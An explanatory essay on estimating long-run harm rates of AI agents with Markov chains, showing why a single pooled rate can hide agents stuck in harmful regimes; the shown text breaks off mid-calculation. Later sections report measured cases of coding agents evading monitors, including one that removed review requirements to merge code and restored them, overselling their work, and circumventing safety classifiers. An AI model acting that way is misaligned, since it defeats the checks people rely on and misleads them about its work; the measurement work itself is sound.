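# Long-run harm rates for AI agents that can get stuck: when one number misleads and what to report

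## Markov chains, long-run averages and the ergodic assumption

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and uses the results to choose what to do next. Evaluators often summarize the danger of such an agent as a harm rate, the number of harmful events per session or per day of work. For an agent that works for months without being reset, the natural measure is the long-run harm rate.

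The long-run harm rate can differ between copies of the same agent. Two copies with the same model and instructions can settle into different patterns of behaviour because one began with old notes in its memory or had an early accident that changed its course. If neither ever leaves its pattern, their harm rates stay different. A single average for both falls somewhere in between, and a reader cannot tell from it how the better or worse copy behaves, or even that there are two kinds. The mathematics of such cases comes from the theory of Markov chains and depends mostly on whether a process can settle into only one pattern or several.

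### States, transitions and harm

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a set of states, one move per step, where the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. The transition matrix *P* is a table of these probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, so every row adds up to one. Multiplying *P* by itself gives the probabilities two steps ahead (*P*²), three steps ahead (*P*³) and so on.

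QuantEcon's *Markov Chains*, an online economics lecture, has an example with the states poor, middle and rich. Somebody in the middle stays there with probability 0.8 and moves to poor or to rich with probability 0.1 each. The rich stay rich with probability 0.8 and otherwise drop to the middle. The poor stay poor with probability 1.

An agent makes choices, which a Markov chain does not seem to have room for. The usual model of a decision maker, the Markov decision process, therefore keeps two sources of chance apart. One is the policy π, the probability π(*a* | *s*) that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The other is the environment, the probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the action then leads to state *s*′. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, show how the two combine:

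*P*(*s*, *s*′) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) · *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

Summing over all actions leaves a plain Markov chain. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) attach a reward to each state or transition of this chain and call the result a Markov reward process. For harm rates, we replace the reward with a harm signal *h*(*s*), the probability that a step spent in state *s* causes a harm. The theorems about long-run averages apply unchanged because they only require the per-step value to be bounded.

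All this requires a fixed policy and a fixed environment. The model's weights, standing instructions, tools and sampling settings must not change, and the same action in the same state must lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities throughout the run. *P* changes if the model is updated mid-run, if the environment drifts, or if the environment contains many other agents that are learning. Baumann and colleagues list the last two among the ways the standard picture fails.

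### Closed classes and transient states

State B is accessible from state A if a run that starts in A has a probability above zero of eventually reaching B. A closed class is a set of states that a run cannot leave and in which every state is accessible from every other. Many textbooks call it a recurrent class. A closed class with only one state, such as "poor", is an absorbing state. States outside the closed classes are transient. A run may visit a transient state many times, but eventually it leaves and never returns.

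These kinds exhaust the possibilities. As MIT's *Markov Chains II* (2018), a set of lecture notes, lays it out, the states of a finite chain divide into separate closed classes plus a remainder of transient states, and no transition leads out of a closed class. A finite chain always has at least one. A chain with exactly one, with or without transient states, is a unichain; a chain with two or more is multichain. (In work on decision processes, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out, "multichain" sometimes means just the general case. Here it keeps the strict sense.)

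Luck and the starting state can affect a chain's long-run behaviour only if it has at least two separate traps. The wealth example has only one closed class. The poor never escape, but the middle can fall into poverty and the rich can fall into the middle, so everybody eventually ends up poor, and luck affects only how long that takes. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two traps. An agent starts on a large frozen island and can cross to either of two smaller ones, from which it cannot return. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent slips sideways. Where it ends up can therefore depend on its policy, its starting square and a few early slips.

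### What the state of an AI agent has to contain

Whether a process is a Markov chain depends on what its state includes. Suppose an agent treats a customer differently once that customer has complained. If the state records only today's conversation, the Markov property fails because earlier complaints still affect what happens next. Adding whether the customer has complained before to the state restores the property.

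The cautious choice of state for a language-model agent is the full history of its observations and actions. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, observe that this history is enough by construction, and look for a shorter substitute. They searched for short programs that update a compact record after every step and give it to the agent in place of the history. The best programs cut the agent's input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld, two simulated text environments, with no detectable loss of success. But the researchers judged a record by whether the agent still completed its tasks. A record can pass that test and still lack a detail that harm depends on, such as a permission that somebody has since withdrawn, so a state used to estimate harm rates needs a separate test.

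The most obvious part of an agent's state is its context, the text the model has in front of it. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a chain whose state is the text in its context window. Each step appends a token (a word fragment), and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The paper proves that this chain is a unichain, with a long-run distribution that does not depend on the prompt. This is because, if every token always has some chance of coming next, any full window can turn into any other by the time all its tokens have been replaced. If the context were the only part of the state, an agent's long-run harm rate would not depend on the prompt either.

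Two things make this less reassuring. First, a decoder that cuts off unlikely tokens sets their probabilities to zero, and the argument then no longer holds. Second, the long run may be very long. In a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, Zekri and colleagues needed about 300 steps to reach the long-run distribution at temperature 1 (temperature sets how evenly a model spreads its choices). At temperature 0.2, a million steps were not enough.

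A deployed agent also has a lot of state outside its context window. In *Quine* (2026), a design that runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process, an agent's state falls into three tiers by lifetime: the context is lost when the process ends, small settings pass to its successors, and files stay on disk. *Memorix* (2026) describes how stored information returns to the context. The software around the agent loads instruction files in full before work begins, the agent opens other files as it works, and some systems search stored memories for passages that resemble the current task. A bad note written on Monday can therefore change the probabilities of the agent's actions on Thursday, even though Monday's conversation is gone.

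*Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines an agent's state even more broadly. It separates agents that reset between tasks from agents whose behaviour depends on what they have accumulated, including memories, lists of open tasks, permissions, passwords and access tokens. It also covers what the agent has already done to the world, such as making payments or deleting files, which often cannot be literally undone. The state used for a harm rate therefore has to include the context, stored memory, files, accounts with their permissions, and past irreversible actions.

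Because of that last item, the theorem no longer applies. A context window can fill up with any text again, but a chain that has passed through "sent the payment" cannot return to "never sent it". By itself, this only creates transient states. Two closed classes arise when different irreversible steps lead to sets of states that never rejoin. How often that happens to real agents is an empirical question, but of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, only 27 provide any way to roll back state.

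The transition matrix of such a system is too large to write down. Zekri and colleagues count about 10⁹⁶³² non-zero entries for GPT-3's context alone. A usable chain therefore has to lump states together, which can destroy the Markov property. To check for this, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, group the steps of an agent's trace into a few clusters, count the moves between clusters, and test whether the previous step helps predict the next one even when the current step is known. If it does, a first-order chain is the wrong model. On seven simulated agent frameworks, their fitted chains predicted the chance of success within a given number of steps to within 0.053 of the held-out data. This is a good fit, but the data were controlled, and they left raw traces from standard agent benchmarks for future work.

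### Two averages and the ergodic theorem

"The average harm rate" can mean two things. The time average follows one run and lets it grow longer:

lim (1/*n*) · [*h*(*X*₁) + *h*(*X*₂) + … + *h*(*X*ₙ)] as *n* → ∞

where *X*ₜ is the state at step *t*. The ensemble average stops the clock at one step and averages over many runs: E[*h*(*X*ₜ)]. The first is what the owner of one agent lives with. The second is closer to what a company sees when it looks at its whole fleet on a given Tuesday.

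A process is ergodic if the two averages agree in the long run, wherever the process starts. Baumann and colleagues call this asymptotic ergodicity, to distinguish it from a stricter version in which the averages must agree at every step. Other authors apply the word to the chain itself. LibreTexts' *Ergodic Markov Chains* requires only that every state be accessible from every other, a property many books call irreducibility. Some authors also require that the chain not move in a fixed cycle.

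The ergodic theorem gives the condition under which a single long-run rate is enough. In UC San Diego's lecture notes, the theorem covers finite chains in which every state can be reached from every other. In such a chain, the share of time a run spends in each state converges, with probability one, to a fixed value that doesn't depend on where the run starts. Adding transient states doesn't change these limits, so the result extends to every unichain.

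1. Pick a state *y* in the closed class. A run from any start reaches *y* sooner or later.
2. Each time the run comes back to *y*, its past stops mattering. The stretches between visits are therefore independent of one another and follow the same law, with some mean length *m*.
3. By the law of large numbers, the run spends a share 1/*m* of its time in *y*. The steps before the first visit are finite in number, and their weight in the average shrinks to nothing.
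4. Multiply each state's share by its harm signal and add up. The sum is the long-run harm rate, the same for every run.

For the ensemble average to settle on this value too, the chain must not be periodic. If an agent alternated strictly between harmless and harmful days, its time average would still converge, but the average over a fleet of such agents that started in the same state would keep alternating. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages agree for unichains without such cycles. They consider the condition mild, because a single state in which the run can stay put is usually enough to prevent periodicity.

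With two closed classes, step 1 fails because a run that enters the class without *y* never reaches *y*. UC Davis's lecture notes extend the argument to any chain by adding one factor, the probability ρ that a run from the given start ever reaches *y*. Runs that reach *y* spend a share 1/*m* of their time there and the rest spend none, so the average over all runs is ρ/*m*. With one closed class, ρ equals 1 from every start and drops out of the formula. With two, it depends on the start and can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Each run still settles to a long-run rate, but runs no longer all settle to the same one, so the expected long-run rate from a given start, known as the gain, may be a rate that no run settles to.

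A stationary distribution is a probability distribution over states that stays the same after another step of the chain. Atia and colleagues note that it is unique if and only if the chain is a unichain. If a chain has two absorbing states, putting all the probability on either one gives a stationary distribution, and so does any mixture of the two. The transition matrix alone doesn't determine which mixture describes the system's long run, because that also depends on where the chain starts.

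Some well-known examples of non-ergodic behaviour differ from the present problem. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that can take a short route through a crowd or a longer, safe one. The short route earns about 89 points a trip, compared with 80 for the longer one, but carries a 1% risk per trip that somebody destroys the robot. Baumann and colleagues class such fatal states as broken ergodicity. Yet a robot that always takes the short route has a single closed class, "destroyed", so its two averages eventually agree, at zero. The average over one trip is the misleading number in this example. Their variation on it is closer to the present problem. The robot may work in a small town or a big city, with different risks and no road between them, and a policy chosen by its average over the two places can be wrong in both.

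Much of the theory excludes this difficulty by assumption. Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, review methods for a setting in which every policy gives a single closed class, so the long-run average is the same from all starts. Atia and colleagues note that research on planning under long-run constraints often omits multichain problems. Assuming a single closed class is reasonable when an engineer designs the environment and can make sure the agent has a way back. For an agent with lasting memory and real accounts, somebody has to check that the assumption holds.

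### A four-state example

This example uses an invented agent and invented numbers. Each step is one working day. The agent begins a run in either a fresh start F, with empty memory, or an inherited start I, with memory carried over from an earlier deployment. Each day, an agent still in F or I may stay there, move to a normal regime N, or move to a trapped regime T, which is a harmful pattern of behaviour. Once it enters N or T, it never leaves.

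| Today | Tomorrow F | Tomorrow I | Tomorrow N | Tomorrow T | Harm per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (fresh start) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| I (inherited start) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| N (normal regime) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| T (trapped regime) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

F and I are transient. N and T are absorbing, so each is its own closed class, which makes the chain multichain. The last column is the harm signal, the probability that a day in a given state causes a harm. It is one in a thousand for N and one in five for T.

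The table simplifies a great deal. Each of its four states stands for an enormous number of detailed ones, and the probability of leaving F is the same on the fiftieth day as on the first, which is unlikely to hold for a real agent with a growing memory. The strongest assumptions are the probabilities of exactly 1 in the rows for N and T, because no amount of watching a real agent could establish them.

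## How the long-run harm rate is computed with several closed classes

The long-run harm rate from a given start depends only on which groups of states a run can end up in, the probability that it ends up in each group, and how much harm it does there. The method is old. Kemeny and Snell developed the theory of absorbing chains, and Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) added rewards and decisions to Markov chains. Recent papers still cite Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) for the general case with several closed classes.

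### Sorting the states

Start by listing the transient states first and then the closed classes, one after another. The transition matrix then falls into blocks, an arrangement known as the canonical form. With two closed classes it looks like this:

| | To transient states | To class 1 | To class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From transient states | *Q* | *R*₁ | *R*₂ |
| From class 1 | 0 | *C*₁ | 0 |
| From class 2 | 0 | 0 | *C*₂ |

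*Q* holds the moves among transient states, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ (together *R*) hold the exits into the closed classes. Each *C* is itself a small Markov chain, because no run leaves a closed class.

The four-state example is already in this order. Its *Q* has 0.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, since a fresh start never turns into an inherited one. The rows of *R* are (0.09, 0.01) for F and (0.05, 0.05) for I. Each closed block is the single number 1.

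The sorting depends only on which transition probabilities are zero. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) uses the fact that the sorting is the same for every policy that gives each available action some probability, however small. For such policies, the environment alone, including the agent's files and accounts, determines which closed classes exist, so retraining the model changes how likely a run is to enter each class but cannot create or remove one. A policy that rules out some actions can produce a different sorting, so a decoder that cuts off unlikely tokens may create a trap that the environment does not contain.

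### Absorption probabilities

Let *b* be the probability that a run from F ends in T. Tomorrow the run enters T with probability 0.01, or it is still in F with probability 0.9 and faces the same prospects as today. If it enters N instead, it never reaches T. So

*b* = 0.01 + 0.9*b*

which gives *b* = 0.1. The same reasoning works for all transient states and all closed classes at once. Let *B* be the table of absorption probabilities, with a row for each transient state and a column for each class. (If a class has several states, first add up its columns in *R*.) Then

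*B* = *R* + *QB*, and therefore *B* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*R*

where the italic *I* is the identity matrix and not the inherited start. The inverse exists because runs eventually leave the transient states for good, so the powers of *Q* shrink to zero and the sum *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + … converges to it.

This inverse is the fundamental matrix, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* credits to Kemeny and Snell. Each entry is the expected number of steps that a run from the row's state spends in the column's state before absorption, counting the first step. An absorption probability is thus the expected number of visits to each transient state times the chance of exit per visit, added up over those states. In the example, the fundamental matrix has 10 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a run spends ten days on average in its starting state. Multiplying *R* by 10 gives *B*:

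| Start | Ends in N | Ends in T |
|---|---|---|
| F (fresh start) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| I (inherited start) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, the split between N and T depends only on the ratio of the two exit probabilities. If a run stayed in F with probability 0.99, left for N with probability 0.009 and left for T with probability 0.001, it would spend a hundred days in F on average instead of ten, but the split would still be nine to one.

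The factor of ten also magnifies small changes in daily behaviour. If F's daily probability of moving to N fell from 0.09 to 0.08 and its probability of moving to T rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the share of fresh runs that end up trapped would double from 10% to 20%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the same kind of calculation to decide which changes to an agent, such as adding a fallback tool, need a new test. Where the entries of the fundamental matrix are large, a small local change may have a large effect and should be tested again.

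That paper fits *Q* and *R* to the recorded steps of language-model agents, with "success" and "failure" as the two absorbing states, so the eventual success rate on a benchmark is an absorption probability. It also compares the formula with simulation on 500 random chains at each of five sizes, from 5 to 500 states. The results always differed by less than five percentage points.

The researchers' fitting method cannot discover a closed class, a limitation that matters more for harm than for task success. They add one to every count so that unseen moves are not treated as impossible, which leaves no zeros in the fitted *Q* and *R*. This is sensible for estimating success rates from short records, but it gives every state that the analyst has not declared absorbing a way to leave. Anyone using this method to estimate the probability of a trapped regime has to decide beforehand which states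 form the trap.

### The harm rate inside one class

Once a run has entered a closed class, the ordinary ergodic theorem applies to it. *Solving Generic Nonarchimedean Semidefinite Programs Using Stochastic Game Algorithms* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and Skomra, 2016) gives two equivalent ways to compute the class rate in an appendix. The first is to take the theorem's weighted sum of harm signals. The second is to pick any state in the class and divide the expected harm between one visit and the next by the expected number of steps between them.

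N and T have only one state each, so their class rates are simply 0.001 and 0.2. But T stands for many detailed states, which could produce a rate of 0.2 in many ways. For example, T might consist of quiet days, when harm never occurs, and active days, when it occurs with probability 0.8. A quiet day leads to an active one with probability 0.1, and an active day leads to a quiet one with probability 0.3. In the long run one day in four is active, so the harm rate is a quarter of 0.8, or 0.2. The second method gives the same answer, because active days recur every four days on average and each has 0.8 expected harms. An observer who saw only a week of quiet days might well think this regime was safe.

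### The limiting matrix and the gain

The limiting matrix combines the absorption probabilities with the behaviour inside each class. It is the average of the powers of *P*:

*P*^∞ = lim (1/*n*) · [*I* + *P* + *P*² + … + *P*ⁿ⁻¹] as *n* → ∞

Each entry is the expected long-run share of time that a run starting in the row's state spends in the column's state. For a finite chain, this average always converges, but the powers of the transition matrix may keep oscillating if a closed class is periodic.

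Most entries follow from the sorting. The columns for transient states are zero because a run spends only a finite number of steps in them. A run that starts inside a closed class stays there, and its long-run share of time in each state is given by that class's stationary distribution.

That leaves the rows of the transient states. Taking one extra step at the start cannot change a long-run expected share, so *P* · *P*^∞ = *P*^∞. Write *X* for the unknown block, from transient states to closed ones, and *W* for the block from closed states to closed ones. The top rows of the equation then read *X* = *QX* + *RW*, with *R* here in its full form, one column per closed state. Solving for *X* gives

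*X* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*RW*

Each entry of *X* is the probability of entering a class times the share of time that the class gives to one of its states. For the example, the whole matrix is:

| From | F | I | N | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A chain with several closed classes has many stationary distributions. *Markov chains revisited* (2020) states that, in general, the one that describes the long run is a mixture of the classes' own distributions, each weighted by the probability that the chain ever enters that class.

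Multiplying the limiting matrix by the harm signals gives the gain for every start at once:

*g* = *P*^∞*h*

- From F: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209
- From I: 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1005
- From N: 0.001
- From T: 0.2

An inherited start therefore leads to almost five times as much long-run harm as a fresh one, even though the agent behaves the same way once it has settled. From F, about 96% of the expected long-run harm comes from the 10% of runs that end up in T.

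To check these numbers, confirm that each state's gain equals its expected gain one step later, or *g* = *Pg*. For F, 0.9 × 0.0209 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0209. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, note that this equation contains no rewards, so any constant vector satisfies it. A table that gave 0.5 for all four states would also pass, so the class rates have to come from a separate calculation.

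The gain also leaves out harms that happen before absorption. Suppose each day in F caused a harm with probability 0.5 instead of 0. A fresh run would then cause five harms on average before settling, as many as a run in N causes in 5,000 days, but the gain from F would still be 0.0209. The gain leaves out a harm that can happen only once for the same reason.

Nor does a real deployment last forever. In the original example, the expected harm rate over the first *n* days from F is

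0.0209 × [1 − 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/*n*]

This comes to about 0.0142 for the first 30 days and 0.0201 for the first 250. The 30-day figure is a third below the gain, however many runs are averaged, because many runs spend much of the month in F, where they do no harm.

### The mix of starts

A company rarely starts all its agents in the same state. If a share *q* of its runs begin in I and the rest in F, the long-run rate for the fleet is the same mixture of the two gains:

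(1 − *q*) × 0.0209 + *q* × 0.1005 = 0.0209 + 0.0796*q*

The fleet's rate is 0.0289 when 90% of starts are fresh, and 0.0607 when half are fresh and half inherit memory from old deployments. Carrying over memory more often more than doubles the rate, even though the model, its instructions and the probabilities in the table stay the same.

This can mislead a company comparing two versions of an agent. For example, an update might halve the probability of ending up in T, from 10% to 5% for fresh starts and from 50% to 25% for inherited ones. The gains then fall to about 0.0110 and 0.0508, so the new version is better from either start. But if the company also raises the share of inherited starts from 10% to 50% when it releases the update, the fleet's rate rises from 0.0289 to 0.0309. Anyone who looked only at the fleet's rate would conclude that the update had made the agent slightly worse.

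A fleet's harm rate therefore depends partly on its starting mix. In the theory of decision processes, both Atia and colleagues and Lee and Ryu define a policy's average reward relative to a distribution over starting states. With a single closed class, this distribution doesn't affect the result, which may be why it is easy to forget.

### What a single run shows

All the rates above are expectations over many runs. For a single run, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) prove in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that the share of time spent in each state converges with probability one to a random limit. The limit depends on which class the run enters, and the absorption probabilities give the chance of entering each class. Once the run is in a class, the ergodic theorem applies there, so the run's average harm converges to that class's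 rate. Nine in ten runs from F settle at 0.001 and one in ten at 0.2, so none settles at the expected rate of 0.0209.

A gain for every start is more informative than one number for the fleet, but it still hides a split whenever the start is transient. The long-run rates of runs from F have a standard deviation of about 0.06, nearly three times their mean. Comparing starts might not reveal the split either. If an inherited start, I, also had odds of nine to one, it would have the same gain as F, and an evaluator who found no difference between them might conclude that the agent had only one long-run pattern.

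Santos and colleagues show that the expected value of an ordinary average is the same however many runs go into it, so a company can safely forecast the total harm of thousands of fresh runs by multiplying by the gain, 0.0209. The split between closed classes matters when the cost of a run is not proportional to its harm rate. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the run's long-run rate, because customers forgive an occasional accident but not a steady stream of them. Squaring the gain gives about 0.00044, but the true expected cost per run is the average of the squares, 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.2², or about 0.0040, which is nine times as much. In a unichain this discrepancy disappears in the long run, because every run settles at the same rate.

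More data from the same run therefore cannot fix the estimate. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, point out that a single trajectory of a multichain process need not provide data from all relevant parts of it. A ten-year log of a run in N would give a very precise estimate of the 0.001 rate but no information about how harmful T is. To learn about T, the evaluator needs another run that either ends up there or starts there.

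### One absorbing state or several closed classes

An agent's long-run rate can depend on luck only if there is more than one closed class. Being able to get permanently stuck is not enough. The wealth example has an absorbing state, yet its long-run average is the same from every start. In the frozen islands of Atia and colleagues, the averages can differ even for an agent that is never trapped in a single square.

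A small change to the four-state example turns it from a chain with several closed classes into a unichain. Suppose a run in the normal regime, N, has a probability of 0.0001 each day of moving into T, from which there is still no return. N is then transient, and T is the only closed class. Every run ends up in T, so the gain is 0.2 from all four states, including N.

Every run now converges to 0.2, so the single number is accurate as a long-run rate, but it is nearly useless for planning. A run that enters N stays there for 10,000 days on average, or 40 years of 250 working days. Its chance of moving to T during the first year is about 2.5%. For that year the leaky agent is almost indistinguishable from the original one, yet its gain from N is 200 times as high.

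Wang and Atia give a minimal example of the same effect. A process earns nothing in its first state and one point per step in a second, absorbing state, which it enters with probability ε per step. The gain from the first state is 1 for every ε above zero and 0 if ε is zero. The gain depends on whether the process is ever absorbed, not on when. An agent certain to fall into a trap tomorrow therefore has the same gain as one certain to fall into it at some point in the next thousand years.

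When there are several closed classes, the average harm rate leaves out the starting state, the probability of ending up in each class, and the harm rate within each class. If there is a single trap that every run eventually reaches, those details add nothing to the average, and the missing information is how long a run takes to get there.

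## The case for one pooled rate

A company that runs thousands of agents has to decide how many engineers to keep on call and how much to set aside for compensation. Both decisions depend on the expected total harm, not on which agents cause it. The simplest way to estimate that total is from a pooled rate, which is the number of harms across all observed runs divided by the number of steps or sessions. A pooled rate hides the split between regimes, but it rests on weaker assumptions than any number that shows the split.

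### Why a fleet can use an average

Expected values add. If *H*₁ is the number of harms in one run, *H*₂ the number in another, and so on, then

E[*H*₁ + *H*₂ + …] = E[*H*₁] + E[*H*₂] + …

This is true even if the runs affect one another, for example because the agents share a memory. Problems shared across runs make the total harder to predict, but its expected value is still the sum of the runs' expected values.

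If 1,000 agents from the four-state example all begin fresh and work for 250 days, the expected harm rate over that period is 0.0201 per agent per day. The company should therefore expect about 5,000 harms, or an average of twenty per working day. About a hundred trapped agents cause nearly all of them. But if every harm costs the same, the total cost is the same as for a fleet in which each agent causes five.

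Suppose an evaluator picks runs at random from the fleet, follows each for as long as it is deployed, and counts the harms. The sample average is then an unbiased estimate of the fleet average, whatever happens inside a run, even if the agents remember everything, drift or get stuck. This doesn't require the ergodic theorem or a Markov chain. Trapped runs appear in the sample about as often as in the fleet, and nobody has to define the trap beforehand.

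The price of this generality is that the sampled runs must match the deployment in their mix of starts and in their length.

A pooled rate also leaves less room for selective reporting. Someone with separate rates for a dozen starting points and several regimes can put the most flattering one in the summary. A single rate over a random sample, with the denominator fixed beforehand, allows few such choices, and anyone with the later data can check it.

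OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a check. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has a candidate model write a new one, and counts how often the new replies show an undesired behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, and later compared them with the rates in real traffic. Across these forecasts and retrospective ones for other models in the GPT-5 series, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were about tenfold. The research paper behind the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), recommends it partly because it turns an evaluation into a forecast that developers can later test.

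OpenAI also compared these forecasts with rates from prompts its staff picked for being difficult. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, the representative sample gave much better estimates of both the direction of the change and the new rate. Difficult prompts are useful for finding failures, but the failure rate on them has no fixed relation to the rate in use. However, OpenAI does not expect the representative sample to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

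### A worked case: 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research organization Transluce, studied how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use. It examined about 8,600 real sessions. Some came from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, gathered from public repositories, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of such agents.

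A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against two rubrics. The first covered monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission. To find evasion, the judge had to identify a check that applied to the work at hand and an act that weakened it, then confirm that the user had not authorized the act. The second covered overselling, in which an agent reports its work as more complete or better tested than the record supports.

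Either kind of misbehaviour counted as severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant. In one case that was both, an agent could not merge its code because the repository required a reviewer's approval and a passing status check. The agent removed both requirements, merged the code, which then went live automatically, and put the requirements back.

The researchers focused most of their checking on avoiding false alarms. Another model, Claude Fable, drafted the rubrics from a description and annotated examples, and the researchers revised them by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe verdicts, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote the strongest case it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. It did not review sessions that the judge had cleared, and the rubrics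 required the judge to count unknown facts towards a verdict of "not severe". The severe rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The last column of this table pools the two sources, weighting each by its number of sessions:

| Share of sessions with | SWE-chat | Transluce's own | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% | 8.8% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
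| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% | 22.2% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

For monitor evasion, the judge reached a verdict on 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat and 3,671 of Transluce's own. The reported rates imply about 95 severe cases in SWE-chat and at most one in Transluce's sessions, since two would have rounded to 0.1%. The pooled rate of 1.1% is calculated correctly but misrepresents both groups. It is little more than half the rate in SWE-chat and at least forty times the rate in Transluce's sessions.

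The 1.1% also depends on the mix of sessions, which happened to be 58% from open-source developers in SWE-chat and 42% from Transluce staff. If SWE-chat's share were 10%, the pooled rate would be about 0.2% at the same group rates. No company's fleet has the original mix, so nobody can use the 1.1% as a forecast. Transluce reports the sources separately, but its summary mentions 8,600 sessions close to a rate of "around 2%", and a hurried reader could easily think the rate applies to all 8,600.

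The users, models and tasks also differ, so the data don't show that the gap comes from a difference between starting states, like the one between F and I. Many coding sessions have no check for an agent to evade. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules for code review. Within SWE-chat, the rate of monitor evasion of any severity ranged from 6.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 25.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the Haiku figure comes from 36 sessions, and Transluce warns against comparing models that worked on different, non-random sets of tasks.

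The 1.9% figure is a share of sessions, and the judge rated each session at its worst point, so a session with ten severe evasions counts the same as a session with one. Multiplying 1.9% by a number of similar sessions gives the expected number of sessions affected, but the number of evasions may be much larger. If agents do get stuck in bad patterns, the difference will be greatest for those agents.

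### What developers publish

Developers' own reports for 2026 use different denominators again. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a deployment simulation based on 54,218 past tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo that turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated the result from 0 to 4, where 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. With one resampled final turn per task as the denominator, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

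This is a good use of a pooled rate. Both models faced the same tasks from the same starting points, so a change in the mix of tasks cannot explain the difference, as it could when a company compares this year's traffic with last year's. Awareness of being evaluated could have distorted the comparison, since Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out all tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3. But the total hides at least one difference in the other direction, since the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI also advises against reading the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ from those of its employees.

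According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, monitoring of internal use caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model). Anthropic gives the same upper limit for Claude Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers and permission checks. The two rates could still differ tenfold, and Anthropic's automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5.

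One completion in ten thousand can't be compared directly with one session in fifty, because a session contains many completions. Sessions in *SWE-chat* average about 59 tool calls. If each call took one completion, and each completion had an independent 0.01% risk, about 0.6% of sessions would contain an event. If events clustered because an agent that has found one workaround keeps using it, fewer sessions would contain an event and those sessions would contain several, but the rate per completion would be the same.

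In deployment simulation, the new model takes over conversations that older models began, so the sample reflects the situations the older models got into. This is a particular weakness for traps. Suppose an update makes the small change to F's daily behaviour that doubled the share of trapped runs from 10% to 20%. The long-run harm rate from a fresh start nearly doubles, to 0.0408. But a simulation that picks random days from the old version's runs and lets the new version act for one day each would show no change. The harm per day in each state is the same as before, and the old version's behaviour determined how many of the runs are in T.

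OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve its estimates. This offers some reassurance about ordinary conversations, but it is weaker evidence about agents that keep memory and permissions for months.

### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues have a more general objection to averages over many runs. They argue that someone who cares how one agent fares over a long time should not judge it by an expected value taken over many agents. Their main illustration is the delivery robot. Its short route averages about 89 points on a single trip, against 80 for the safe route, but each trip on the short route carries a 1% risk of destroying the robot.

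The example is easier to judge with the later trips worked out. A completed trip on the short route earns 90 points, and a robot gets through *n* such trips with probability 0.99ⁿ, so its expected total is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

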